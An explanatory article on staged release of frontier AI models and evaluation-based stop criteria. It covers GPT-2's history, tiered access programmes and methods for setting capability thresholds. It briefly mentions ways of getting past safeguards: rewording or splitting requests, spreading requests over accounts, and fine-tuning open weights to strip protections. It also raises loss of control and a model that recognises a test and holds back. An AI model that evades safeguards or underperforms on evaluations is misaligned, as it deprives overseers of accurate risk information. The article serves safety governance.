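# Staged release of frontier AI models and evaluation-based criteria for stopping them

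## What staged release and kill-switch criteria are

Staged release means making an AI model available in steps, each of which reaches more people or unlocks more of what the model can do. A kill-switch criterion, or stop criterion, is a rule the developer writes in advance for when a test result, or something it observes while the model is in use, requires a delay, restriction, rollback or shutdown. Releasing in steps gives the developer points at which it can stop.

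Both practices mainly concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Which models count as frontier changes quickly. GPT-2, a language model whose 2019 release made the phrase "staged release" familiar, set records on several language tests that year but is no longer a frontier model.

Developers and outside testers run evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities, its behaviour, or how well its safeguards hold. Some are scored exams, while others are closer to experiments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the latter, the uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model's help and how well they do it with, for example, only an internet connection.

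Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capable model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for misuse, limit who gets access, and protect the model's files against theft. These measures can fail. Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or breaking it into harmless-looking pieces. This is one reason to release a new model in stages. Tests before release also miss some risks. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) points out that some dangers appear only when a model interacts with real users and other systems, and that a model can gain abilities after release, when somebody connects it to new tools or finds a better way to prompt it.

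A kill switch is the means of halting a model quickly, including the technical controls and the people with the authority to use them. Nuclear plants, stock exchanges and lifts have similar mechanisms. The switch is separate from the criterion for using it. A company may be able to cut off a model within minutes without having agreed on what would justify doing so, or it may have a carefully written rule but no rehearsed way of carrying it out.

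### GPT-2, and how the term has shifted

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI published a version with 124 million and withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code. It worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). OpenAI knew that some other researchers could rebuild the model, but it hoped that withholding it would keep their number small at first and give the field time to discuss what it should publish.

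The phrase "staged release" came three months later. In May OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters and described it as the next step in a series. MIT Technology Review reported this as a revision of the company's earlier stance. A version with 774 million parameters followed in August and the full model in November. (OpenAI's early posts give the smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.) OpenAI spaced out the releases so that people could assess the models, debate their effects on society, and see what each release had done before the next one.

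In May, OpenAI weighed how easily different users could get coherent text out of each size of GPT-2, how soon others would publish something similar, what uses it could observe, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. It also shared the larger versions early with outside researchers. By August, four institutions were studying the full model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Cornell University studied whether readers fall for machine-written disinformation, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined use by extremists, and the University of Oregon studied bias. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software can still detect GPT-2's text after someone has fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller set of chosen material).

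The evidence on GPT-2 was mixed. Middlebury researchers showed that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. Readers in Cornell's study gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* cites the small increase from the 774-million version as a reason to release the full model. It also reports no strong evidence of misuse, but this finding deserves only modest weight because people were by then running the smaller versions on their own machines, where OpenAI could not monitor them.

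By then there was little left to withhold, because OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and others had published larger models before November. OpenAI finished the staged release so that later developers would have a complete example to study.

OpenAI changed its method with GPT-3 in 2020. It kept the model on its own servers and let approved users send requests through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. OpenAI gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, smaller firms could not afford to run so large a model themselves, and it felt safer to widen access over time than to publish a model and lose the power to adjust access later. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes the general idea that a model's owner can let people use it, within limits, without giving them a file they can copy.

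The meaning of "staged release" changed as the practice changed. For GPT-2, it meant publishing weaker versions before the strongest. The forum post *Staged release* argues that for hosted models the term has no precise definition, and roughly means that a developer limits the release at first and uses that period to find and fix problems. The developer might begin with a weaker version, with few users (as in the restricted releases of 2026), or with some functions, such as fine-tuning, switched off. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) names the two practices separately, as staged release of model weights and gradual release of model access.

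Staging the release of a hosted model may not achieve much. *Staged release* argues that most new models are only slightly better than the last, so there is no big jump to soften, and that a developer gains little from staging if it already tests well, leaves a margin for error and monitors use. But the post concedes that no company seemed to do all of that very well, and that staging would matter more once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. That condition now looks much closer to being met. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons.

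### The six parts of a stop criterion

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, but it had no stop criterion. In August it said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might change its plan to publish the full model, but it didn't specify which findings or how much misuse. The credibility surveys show why that matters. In August OpenAI cited research in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles, and wrote that such results made it more cautious. In November Cornell's credibility scores made it more willing to publish. Both interpretations are defensible, so a developer that decides what a score means only after seeing it can justify either holding a model back or publishing it.

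A complete criterion has six parts. The table gives an invented example for a model that might be good at breaking into computer networks.

| Part | What it settles | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Which test counts | The model attacks 40 simulated company networks, ten times each |
| Metric | What the testers measure | The share of networks it takes over at least once without human help |
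| Level | Which result sets off the rule | 20%, or 8 of the 40 networks |
| Action | What the company then does | It postpones the public release and limits the model to vetted security teams |
| Person responsible | Who must give the order | The head of safety, or a named deputy |
| Deadline | How soon | Within 24 hours of the testers recording the result |

Suppose the model takes control of nine of the 40 networks. That is 22.5%, so the rule applies and the head of safety has a day to act. People can still argue about whether the test was sound, but the required response is already set.

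The choice of metric can determine whether the same model, given the same test, is stopped from release. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of success on any single attempt, whichever network it attacks. If the testers count the share of all attempts that succeed, they should expect a score of about 5%, far below the 20% level. If they count the share of networks the model breaches at least once in ten independent attempts, they should expect about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), which is double the level and would stop the release.

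A technical team is most likely to forget the last two parts, the named person and the deadline. Everyone can wait for someone else to give the order if no one is named, and the order can come after months of use if there is no deadline. O'Brien and colleagues ask developers to set triggers in advance, write a response plan with clear roles, and decide who has the authority to act. They would leave some restrictions to human judgement but let others take effect automatically, where a failure could spread faster than people can meet.

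Policy documents call rules like these "if-then commitments". AI companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to set thresholds for severe risks.

### Four things a criterion can trigger

Not releasing the model at all disrupts the public least, because nobody outside the company depends on it yet. But the company's own staff may already be using the model (internal deployment), and a rule that only forbids release lets them continue.

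A company can restrict access to a model by blocking particular users or admitting only named ones, capping the number of requests per hour, filtering certain outputs, forbidding high-stakes uses, or cutting the model off from tools such as a web browser. O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining these measures to fit the threat. For example, a filter suits a model that might reveal a dangerous biological design, while a cap on requests suits one that somebody is using to mass-produce misinformation.

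In a rollback, the company replaces the released version with an earlier one. This keeps the service running, but it helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault. If that is unclear, the company may have to withdraw several versions together.

Shutting down a model ends the service altogether, which can mean taking the model off the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, or destroying its files. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days because it presented false statements as fact. These decisions were easy because almost nothing depended on either model yet. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more once customers have built a model into their own products, because a sudden shutdown could then cause serious economic harm or even deaths.

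### Why a company can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights

Rollback and shutdown work only if the company still controls the model. A company keeps control of a hosted model because the model runs on computers that the company owns or rents, and users receive only its answers. The company can therefore change a filter for everyone at once, close an account, swap in an earlier version, or stop answering.

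Weights are the learned numbers that largely determine a model's answers. Anyone who has the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model without asking its developer. Once a developer has published the weights, no one can roll back every copy. Sites for sharing models and code, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

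A developer can ship monitoring tools along with a model's weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that users can trivially switch them off, and people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it acknowledged in the *gpt-oss model card* that it would be unable to add protections afterwards or revoke access. It had to look for dangers before release, so it fine-tuned the models for harmful purposes itself. It reported that the altered versions did not reach its threshold for high capability.

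Partial releases have a poor record, and a stage lasts only as long as the developer can keep the withheld files to itself. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Shevlane notes that users could find substitutes for the missing code online. In 2022 the company Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

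Of the four actions, the developer of an open-weight model can fully enforce only the decision not to release it, and only before the weights are published. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* suggests that developers first offer the model through an API, study it there, and publish the weights only when confident that the risk is minimal.

Shutting down a hosted model doesn't prevent other models from having the same dangerous ability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by six months to a year. If that gap holds, a downloadable model could have the same ability within about a year.

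## How a release is divided into stages

Because downloadable models tend to catch up, a company that restricts its newest hosted model gains only some months of control. The company has to decide who gets the model first, which functions they can use, and what must happen before the next group gets access.

Meta's safety policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (revised April 2026), lists five types of deployment. In an internal deployment, only Meta's staff can use the model. A limited deployment gives the final version to a few vetted outsiders, while a controlled deployment gives the model to a small percentage of a product's users before the rest. In a closed release, Meta makes the model widely available in its products but keeps the weights private, and in an open release it publishes them. Meta presents these as options, so a model need not pass through all five.

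The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier AI developers, gives an example of the order in which a developer might widen access. The developer could start with a small group of outside users or research partners who have signed strict monitoring agreements, then add verified commercial customers with specific uses, then academics with suitable credentials, and finally the public. A developer that mainly wanted to find faults might well admit the academics before the customers.

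### Seven stages

The sequence below roughly combines the two lists and treats trusted access and blocked capabilities as separate stages. Developers often merge or skip stages.

| Stage | Who gets in | What the developer limits | What should permit the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The company's staff | The model's network access, tools and time working alone | Tests for dangerous abilities, and no unresolved incident in internal use |
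| Outside testers | Specialist firms, government bodies, chosen researchers | Little in the model itself, because testers need its full ability | Repairs to the serious faults that testers found, and a retest |
| Limited preview | A few vetted organisations | The number of users and their purposes | Evidence that monitoring works on real tasks |
| Trusted access | Anyone who passes a check of identity and purpose | Uses outside the approved purpose | Safeguards that hold against people nobody has checked |
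| General release with blocked capabilities | The public | Dangerous requests, risky tools, sometimes fine-tuning | Evidence that unblocking a function adds little risk |
| Full general release | The public | Only what the usage rules forbid | Tests of versions that the developer has itself altered for harm |
| Published weights | Anyone with a powerful enough computer | Nothing that a user cannot remove | There is no later stage |

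Internal deployment is the safest stage for some dangers but not for all. Meta expects cyber, chemical and biological catastrophes to come mainly from hostile use of models that outsiders can reach. But it considers loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down a system, about as likely in internal deployment as in any other. Restricting who can use the model gives little protection against that danger, so the developer has to limit the model itself. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers cutting the model off from sensitive systems, requiring a person's approval before it runs code, and capping how long it may work on its own. Internal deployment also lets developers learn how the model behaves during long tasks on real systems, which a short test can't show.

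Outside testers measure what the model can do and how easily its safeguards fail, so they need more access than customers get. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect an attacker to have, including higher request limits or even the weights, so that any error is toward overestimating the risk. This access makes the testers themselves a security risk, so developers may vet them more heavily than later users.

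A limited preview shows how competent people use the model for real work. The developer can see which legitimate requests the model wrongly refuses and whether its monitoring can distinguish unusual use from harmful use. Trusted access instead tests whether the developer can check many applicants without approving people who shouldn't have access.

Meta's controlled deployment doesn't fit neatly into the table because its participants are ordinary, unvetted users. If the new model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than its predecessors, Meta promises to do a preliminary assessment first and to add safeguards if it finds materially higher risk. Meta publishes the full report in connection with the wider release, so some members of the public may use a model before outsiders can read what Meta found.

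General release opens the model to people whom every earlier stage excluded, including determined attackers, and brings enough traffic for rare failures to appear. After releasing the weights, the developer learns mostly from what other people choose to publish.

The tests have to change with the stage, so a model that passes at one stage can fail at the next. For internal use, Meta tests the cyber abilities of the base model. If outsiders will use the model through an app or an API, testers also give it tools and scaffolding (software that lets it plan and carry out long tasks). If the weights will be published, or the API allows fine-tuning, they fine-tune the model as well, because an attacker could do the same.

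### What should open the next stage

The Frontier Model Forum recommends expanding access "as controls are validated" and using data from each stage to inform the next. This advice is sensible but doesn't define validation, so a developer could follow it and still decide after each stage that whatever it had seen was good enough.

A rule for widening access needs the same six parts as a stop criterion, plus a default. Suppose a preview lasts 30 days and general release follows unless the developer detects a problem. If the monitoring breaks down, the developer detects nothing and the release goes ahead. Under the opposite default, access isn't widened until the developer has evidence that wider access is safe, so broken monitoring delays the release. This default can delay a harmless model unnecessarily, but it is safer when the developer knows little.

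Meta uses the cautious default for cyber risk. Its testers begin with simple hacking exercises, each against a single target with minimal defences. An exercise counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts works. If the model solves at least 75% of the exercises in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" risk for that deployment and delays the deployment until testers have finished a harder set of challenges, such as breaking into a network of several machines with standard defences.

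### Four ways to limit a stage

Companies can restrict a stage by user, capability, volume or the strength of the safeguards. Most stages combine these restrictions, but it helps to consider them separately because each fails differently.

Restricting access to approved users does not protect against an approved user who turns hostile or a thief who takes over an approved account. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers might require users with enhanced access to follow good security practices themselves.

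Restricting capability means withholding a function from everyone in the stage. A developer might not offer fine-tuning, or might leave the model without a web browser. This kind of limit is fairly robust, because no prompt can make a model use a browser it isn't connected to, but it also denies the function to people who have a good use for it.

Volume limits cap the number of requests or the share of users who get the new model. They reduce how much can go wrong before somebody notices, but they are a poor defence where a single answer can do the damage, as with a working design for a weapon.

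The last method leaves the ability in the model and varies how strictly safeguards restrict its use. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, verified medical researchers working on vaccines get a version with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens, while everyone else keeps the standard one. This allows fine distinctions between users, but an attacker could still get past the safeguards and use the ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) warns that attackers can spread the pieces of a malicious request over several accounts so that no single account looks suspicious.

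### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It withheld the model from general use and gave it to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software. Anthropic (2026) named eleven launch partners, among them Microsoft, Google, Apple, the security company CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and rated the model above all but the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) reported the day after the announcement that the model had already found thousands of significant vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers.

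Carvão called the restriction a departure from how companies had released proprietary frontier models until then. It departed at least from recent practice, though OpenAI had also limited GPT-3 to approved users at first. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had a specific danger in mind and chose partners who could act on it.

Anthropic published a 244-page model card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published one for a model it wasn't selling. Outsiders knew less about how the restriction would end. The article also reports that Anthropic announced no plans for a commercial release, so outsiders had no schedule to hold the company to.

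Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that send requests flagged as risky to a weaker model, which can do less harm. Compared with a flat refusal, this gives a legitimate user some help and gives an attacker only what the weaker model can offer. The approach depends on sorting requests correctly. An attacker whose request slips past the safeguards gets the full model, and an administrator trying to protect a server may get worse advice because the request looks risky.

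To move beyond the restricted stage, Anthropic released a related model with stronger protection rather than opening Mythos Preview to everyone. On October 1, Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* still described Mythos Preview as limited to a small number of trusted organisations. The US government also disrupted the wider release in June, when it briefly forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable and Mythos models.

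### Tiers for security work

Project Glasswing began with a list of partners and later opened to applications from security teams. Anthropic now divides it into three access tiers, and teams apply for the one that suits their work. Existing members are to move to the Specialized Access tier. Every tier includes the company's most capable models, among them Claude Mythos 5.1.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 cyber report describes pilot schemes that give qualifying defenders tiered access to enhanced capabilities for defensive work, such as simulating attacks on water treatment plants in order to protect them. The report links to OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

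A company widens a preview by inviting another group, but it can widen a tiered programme one applicant at a time, and the main condition for access concerns the applicant. Outsiders such as security teams can therefore find out how to get access, but the rule doesn't specify when a capability will be safe enough for people who never apply.

The condition is also hard to enforce. The Frontier Model Forum points out that applicants can fabricate credentials, people change employers, legitimate organisations have malicious insiders, and manual checks are difficult to do at scale. Checks also go out of date, so a company needs to repeat them or monitor what approved users do. Developers can look for logins from unexpected countries or strange patterns of requests, but in its earlier report the forum thinks access without detailed monitoring may be more appropriate where users handle classified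 material. Developers could then have the least oversight of some of the users with the loosest safeguards.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google had tried a restricted release on a smaller scale before Argon. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a limited pilot of 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model specialised for finding and patching software flaws. Only governments and trusted partners would get it, with access "expanding over time". Google also set up the Fairwind Program. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes it as bringing the company's AI to a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security firms. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* adds healthcare providers and telecommunications services as examples of the defenders it wants to reach early.

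On September 30, Google applied the same idea to its most powerful general model. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon". At first, only vetted cybersecurity experts could use it. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Google also voluntarily gave the US government early access and planned to gather testers' feedback before a wide release. Google had already trained Argon to refuse requests that would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

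Google said in advance that paying API customers and subscribers to AI Ultra, one of its paid plans, would get access next, according to Kanchwala in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, but it gave no date for a general launch. Its condition for expanding access was much vaguer than the order. Schenck (2026) writes in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that access would expand once Google was convinced that the model was robust enough, which gave nobody outside the company a way to tell whether the condition had been met.

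On October 13, Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. According to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), API customers, Ultra subscribers and also Pro subscribers got the model that day, through the Gemini app and Google's search engine. Google had outlined separate steps 13 days earlier but combined them into one large step. It published its account of the model's safety and security, Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, on the same day, too late for others to apply it as a test before the release.

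Without a criterion written down in September, an outsider can't tell whether the model passed or the company was simply ready to launch. The order of the groups doesn't help much either, because a paid subscription is little evidence of what someone intends to do. The short stage isn't evidence of carelessness, though. The experts' feedback may have been excellent, and 13 days may have been enough.

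Google kept its trusted channel after the general release and expanded Fairwind to hundreds of additional partners.

### What staging gains and what it costs

For cybersecurity, the main argument for staged release is that it gives defenders time. The ability to find a flaw helps whoever uses it first, and both Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* and Google DeepMind describe their programmes as a head start for defenders. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If other developers kept to the trend, rival models would catch up in roughly November.

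Anthropic used nine weeks of that time before it released Fable 5, and relied on safeguards for the rest. Google's experts had exclusive access to Argon for less than two weeks. A model may find a flaw in an afternoon, but someone then has to write a fix, test it and persuade users to install it. Two weeks is enough to start this work on important software, but probably not enough to finish it. Members of Fairwind may have had a longer head start through Google's earlier models, but for Argon itself, the argument that early access gives people time to fix flaws is weak. Google's better argument is that the testers could report problems before millions of people had the model.

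The second benefit, evidence from real use, applies even when there is no race with attackers. A developer can correct a filter for a few dozen organisations with little disruption. After general release, the same change may break products that customers have built, and any mistake affects every user.

However, some complain that the first stage favours organisations that are already strong. Anthropic's launch partners were mostly very large companies. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that smaller organisations may lack the staff to meet strict vetting requirements, and that advanced defences may reach only well-resourced organisations, leaving gaps elsewhere. A small-town hospital is about as attractive to a blackmailer as a bank, but it is much less likely to have a security team that can apply for access.

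The usual reply is that the partners also protect other people. When Microsoft repairs Windows or the Linux Foundation's members repair a shared component, the hospital gets the repair without needing access to the model. This is a good reason to choose such partners first, but those repairs don't cover software that the hospital commissioned for itself or old equipment that nobody updates. The later expansions (applications to Glasswing and hundreds of new members in Fairwind) matter more for those systems. Meta goes some way towards this in its own policy by saying it will consider giving defenders differential access, with widely used open-source projects among its examples.

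Restricting access also prevents some defensive work. An independent researcher who would have found a serious flaw with Mythos Preview in April could not use it, and there is no way to count the flaws missed this way. Blocking capabilities in a general release has the same effect, because a request to test one's own server can look just like a request to attack someone else's. Meta acknowledges that the two are hard to tell apart and proposes to offer the blocked capabilities to trusted customers. Restrictions also hold attackers back, but only while attackers have no comparable model. The case for a restriction therefore weakens as rivals catch up, and a company that keeps one in place for a year should be able to explain why it needs the extra months.

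Small groups also miss rare harms. If a model fails badly once in a million conversations, a preview with ten thousand conversations has about a 1% chance of showing it. A larger stage is more likely to reveal such failures, but the choice of users matters too. A vetted security engineer will not try to defraud pensioners or ask the model for medical advice in the middle of the night, so even a flawless preview with such users provides little evidence about how the model handles either.

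As partial remedies, developers can hire people to attack the model or pay members of the public who report ways around its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum lists both among its methods. A controlled deployment to a small percentage of ordinary users, like Meta's, brings in the people whom vetting excludes. Some failures will still appear only after general release. The forum expects safeguards to become less effective as people find new ways around them, so a developer that stops monitoring the model once it is generally available will miss those failures.

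## Turning an evaluation result into a stop rule

Monitoring a model after release helps only if the developer has decided which results would make it stop. No test can show in advance whether a model will help somebody shut down a hospital. Testers can count how many hacking exercises the model solves, but the hard part of writing a stop rule is working out how that count relates to the risk of such an attack.

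### From a feared harm to a number

Developers start with threat modelling, which means working out who might use a model to cause harm and how. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two ways to begin. Analysts can take a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that causes a financial crisis, and ask how a model might help someone bring it about. They can also take something the model does well and ask how people might misuse it. Good threat modelling usually combines the two and ends with a scenario specific enough to identify the attackers and the tasks they would need help with.

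*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) quantifies such a scenario by estimating how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes per year, how likely the attack is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. It makes these estimates first for attackers without AI, then works out how much a model would change them.

Suppose 100 criminal groups each try to break into ten hospital networks a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $2 million of damage. That makes 50 successful attacks and $100 million of damage a year. Suppose also that a company decides its model may add at most $50 million a year to this. If the model affects only the chance of success, it reaches the limit when it raises that chance from 5% to 7.5%.

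The company's security advisers conclude that a model could make that difference if it carried out most of a break-in without expert help. This is the capability threshold. Testers can't try the model on real hospitals, so they use an indicator, the share of 40 realistic hacking tasks that the model solves. The advisers think a model that solves half of them has probably reached the threshold, so 50% becomes the trigger.

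The trigger depends on every number used to set it. If criminals start making twice as many attempts, the model would use up the $50 million by raising the chance of success to only 6.25%, so the company should lower the trigger even though the model hasn't changed. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers expect developers to keep revising capability thresholds for similar reasons as society adapts to AI. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) use phishing as a case study and propose keeping the estimates in a Bayesian network, a statistical model of linked probabilities that analysts can update when new evidence arrives.

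The step from a test score to a real-world probability is probably the weakest. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) attempted this step using five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The easiest task took the fastest human team seven minutes, and the hardest took five and a half hours. For each task, cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware if that were the hardest task the group's AI model could solve.

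Without a model, the group's chance of success was 25%. The experts put it at 30–35% with the models available at the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve nearly the whole benchmark. They disagreed widely, and only seven of them answered every question. A company whose limit was a 50% chance couldn't tell from these figures whether a top score should stop a release.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

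The $50 million limit is a risk threshold because it limits the harm itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

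Aviation uses risk thresholds directly. Murray and colleagues cite a US rule that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers in established industries can often estimate such risks from records of component failures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that AI developers have no comparable history, may face new kinds of failure, and would have to model complicated interactions between technology and society. Setting a risk threshold also means deciding how much harm is acceptable in return for the benefits, and the forum thinks many groups should take part in that decision.

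Capability thresholds are easier to apply than thresholds that depend on facts a company can't measure, such as the number of criminal groups in the world. A company can test for a capability on its own computers, for example by running 40 hacking tasks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by a research organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025.

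A company that uses a capability threshold still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that a company without an explicit limit sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, which makes the limit hard for outsiders to examine. All twelve companies they assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The companies' thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

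Developers also have to choose a baseline for measuring added risk. With a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, the standard stays the same whatever other companies release. With a moving baseline, the developer counts only the risk its model adds beyond that of tools already available. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a moving baseline can lead to "risk creep". If ten releases each raise the risk by 2% over the one before, the total rises by about 22%, even though no single release looks dangerous. A fixed baseline prevents this, but a company that sticks to one may fall behind less careful competitors.

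### Safeguards as a second condition

A model that crosses a capability threshold may still be safe to release if the safeguards are strong enough. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence in which the developer first checks whether the model has the dangerous ability and, if it does, whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough for release or further training. Stelling and colleagues want developers to set a measurable level for each check, so that a given level of ability requires a given level of protection. The developer should commit in advance to pausing if the safeguards can't reach that level.

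In the hospital example, the company might write that it will not release a model that solves at least 50% of the tasks unless the model's safeguards pass a separate test. That test might best measure how long a skilled team needs to find a method that reliably gets past the safeguards. The company could require, for example, that three specialists fail to find one in 200 hours of work. Counting how many harmful requests get through can be misleading because a real attacker keeps trying, and even a 1% chance of success per attempt grows to about 63% over 100 independent attempts.

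As a cautious default, a safeguard test that is unfinished by the planned release date should count as failed.

Some people also want limits that no safeguard can lift. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, call these red lines. In autumn 2024, they asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Support for pausing development averaged 1.27 when a model crosses a red line, and 0.83 when a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company can't provide adequate safeguards.

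### A capability test with 40 tasks

Suppose the model in the hospital example solves 18 of the 40 tasks, or 45%. This is below the stop line of 50%, so a company in a hurry might release the model.

But the 40 tasks are only a sample of the systems that an attacker could meet. The model might have solved 15 or 22 of another 40 tasks of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval accounts for this variation by giving a range, calculated with a method that captures the true success rate in 95% of repeated tests. For 18 out of 40, the interval runs from roughly 30% to 60%, so the true rate could be above the stop line. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would solve fewer than 20 of the 40 tasks about 44% of the time.

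The textbook formula for the interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. It works adequately here, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that it is unreliable for small tests, especially when a model solves almost nothing or almost everything. If the model solved none of the 40 tasks, the formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the true rate were certain. The Wilson interval, one of the methods the paper recommends, would extend to about 9%. This matters for stop rules because a dangerous ability may first appear as a few rare successes. The paper also warns about related tasks. Five tasks on each of eight hospital networks usually provide less information than 40 unrelated tasks, because a model that gets into a network once will probably do well on the other four tasks there.

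Even with a correct interval, the company still has to decide how to handle the uncertainty. It could stop the release only when it is confident that the model is above the line, which would require at least 27 solved tasks. Or it could stop unless it is confident that the model is below the line, in which case 14 solved tasks would be enough to stop. The written rule needs to specify which applies, because a score of 18 would stop the release only under the second.

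An early-warning line lets the company respond to uncertain results without stopping for every one. Suppose the company sets the line at 35%, or 14 tasks, the lowest score whose interval still reaches 50%. A model with a true rate of 50% would score below it only about 2% of the time.

The model that solved 18 tasks has crossed the early-warning line, so the company keeps it at the current stage, starts the safeguard test and gives the model more tasks. Suppose the company uses ten times as many tasks and the model solves 180 out of 400. The score is still 45%, but the interval now runs from about 40% to just under 50%, so the company can reasonably conclude that the model is below the stop line.

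The early-warning line also produces false alarms. A model with a true rate of 30% would set it off about 30% of the time. That is tolerable if a warning leads to more testing, but less so if it cancels the release.

The gap between the lines also has to allow for progress. Suppose the scores of new versions rise by five percentage points a month and the company tests every three months. A model that scores 34%, just below the early-warning line, could be followed by one that scores 49% at the next test. That increase would use up the 15-point gap and leave no margin for measurement error. The company would need to test more often or lower the early-warning line.

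*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed Google's early-warning alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. Google thought a later revision might reach the full capability threshold within a few months, so it sped up its work on safeguards.

These calculations account only for chance in which tasks the testers chose. If the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, or the model recognised the test and held back, the score will be too low and the calculations can't correct it.

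### Counting harms during a rollout

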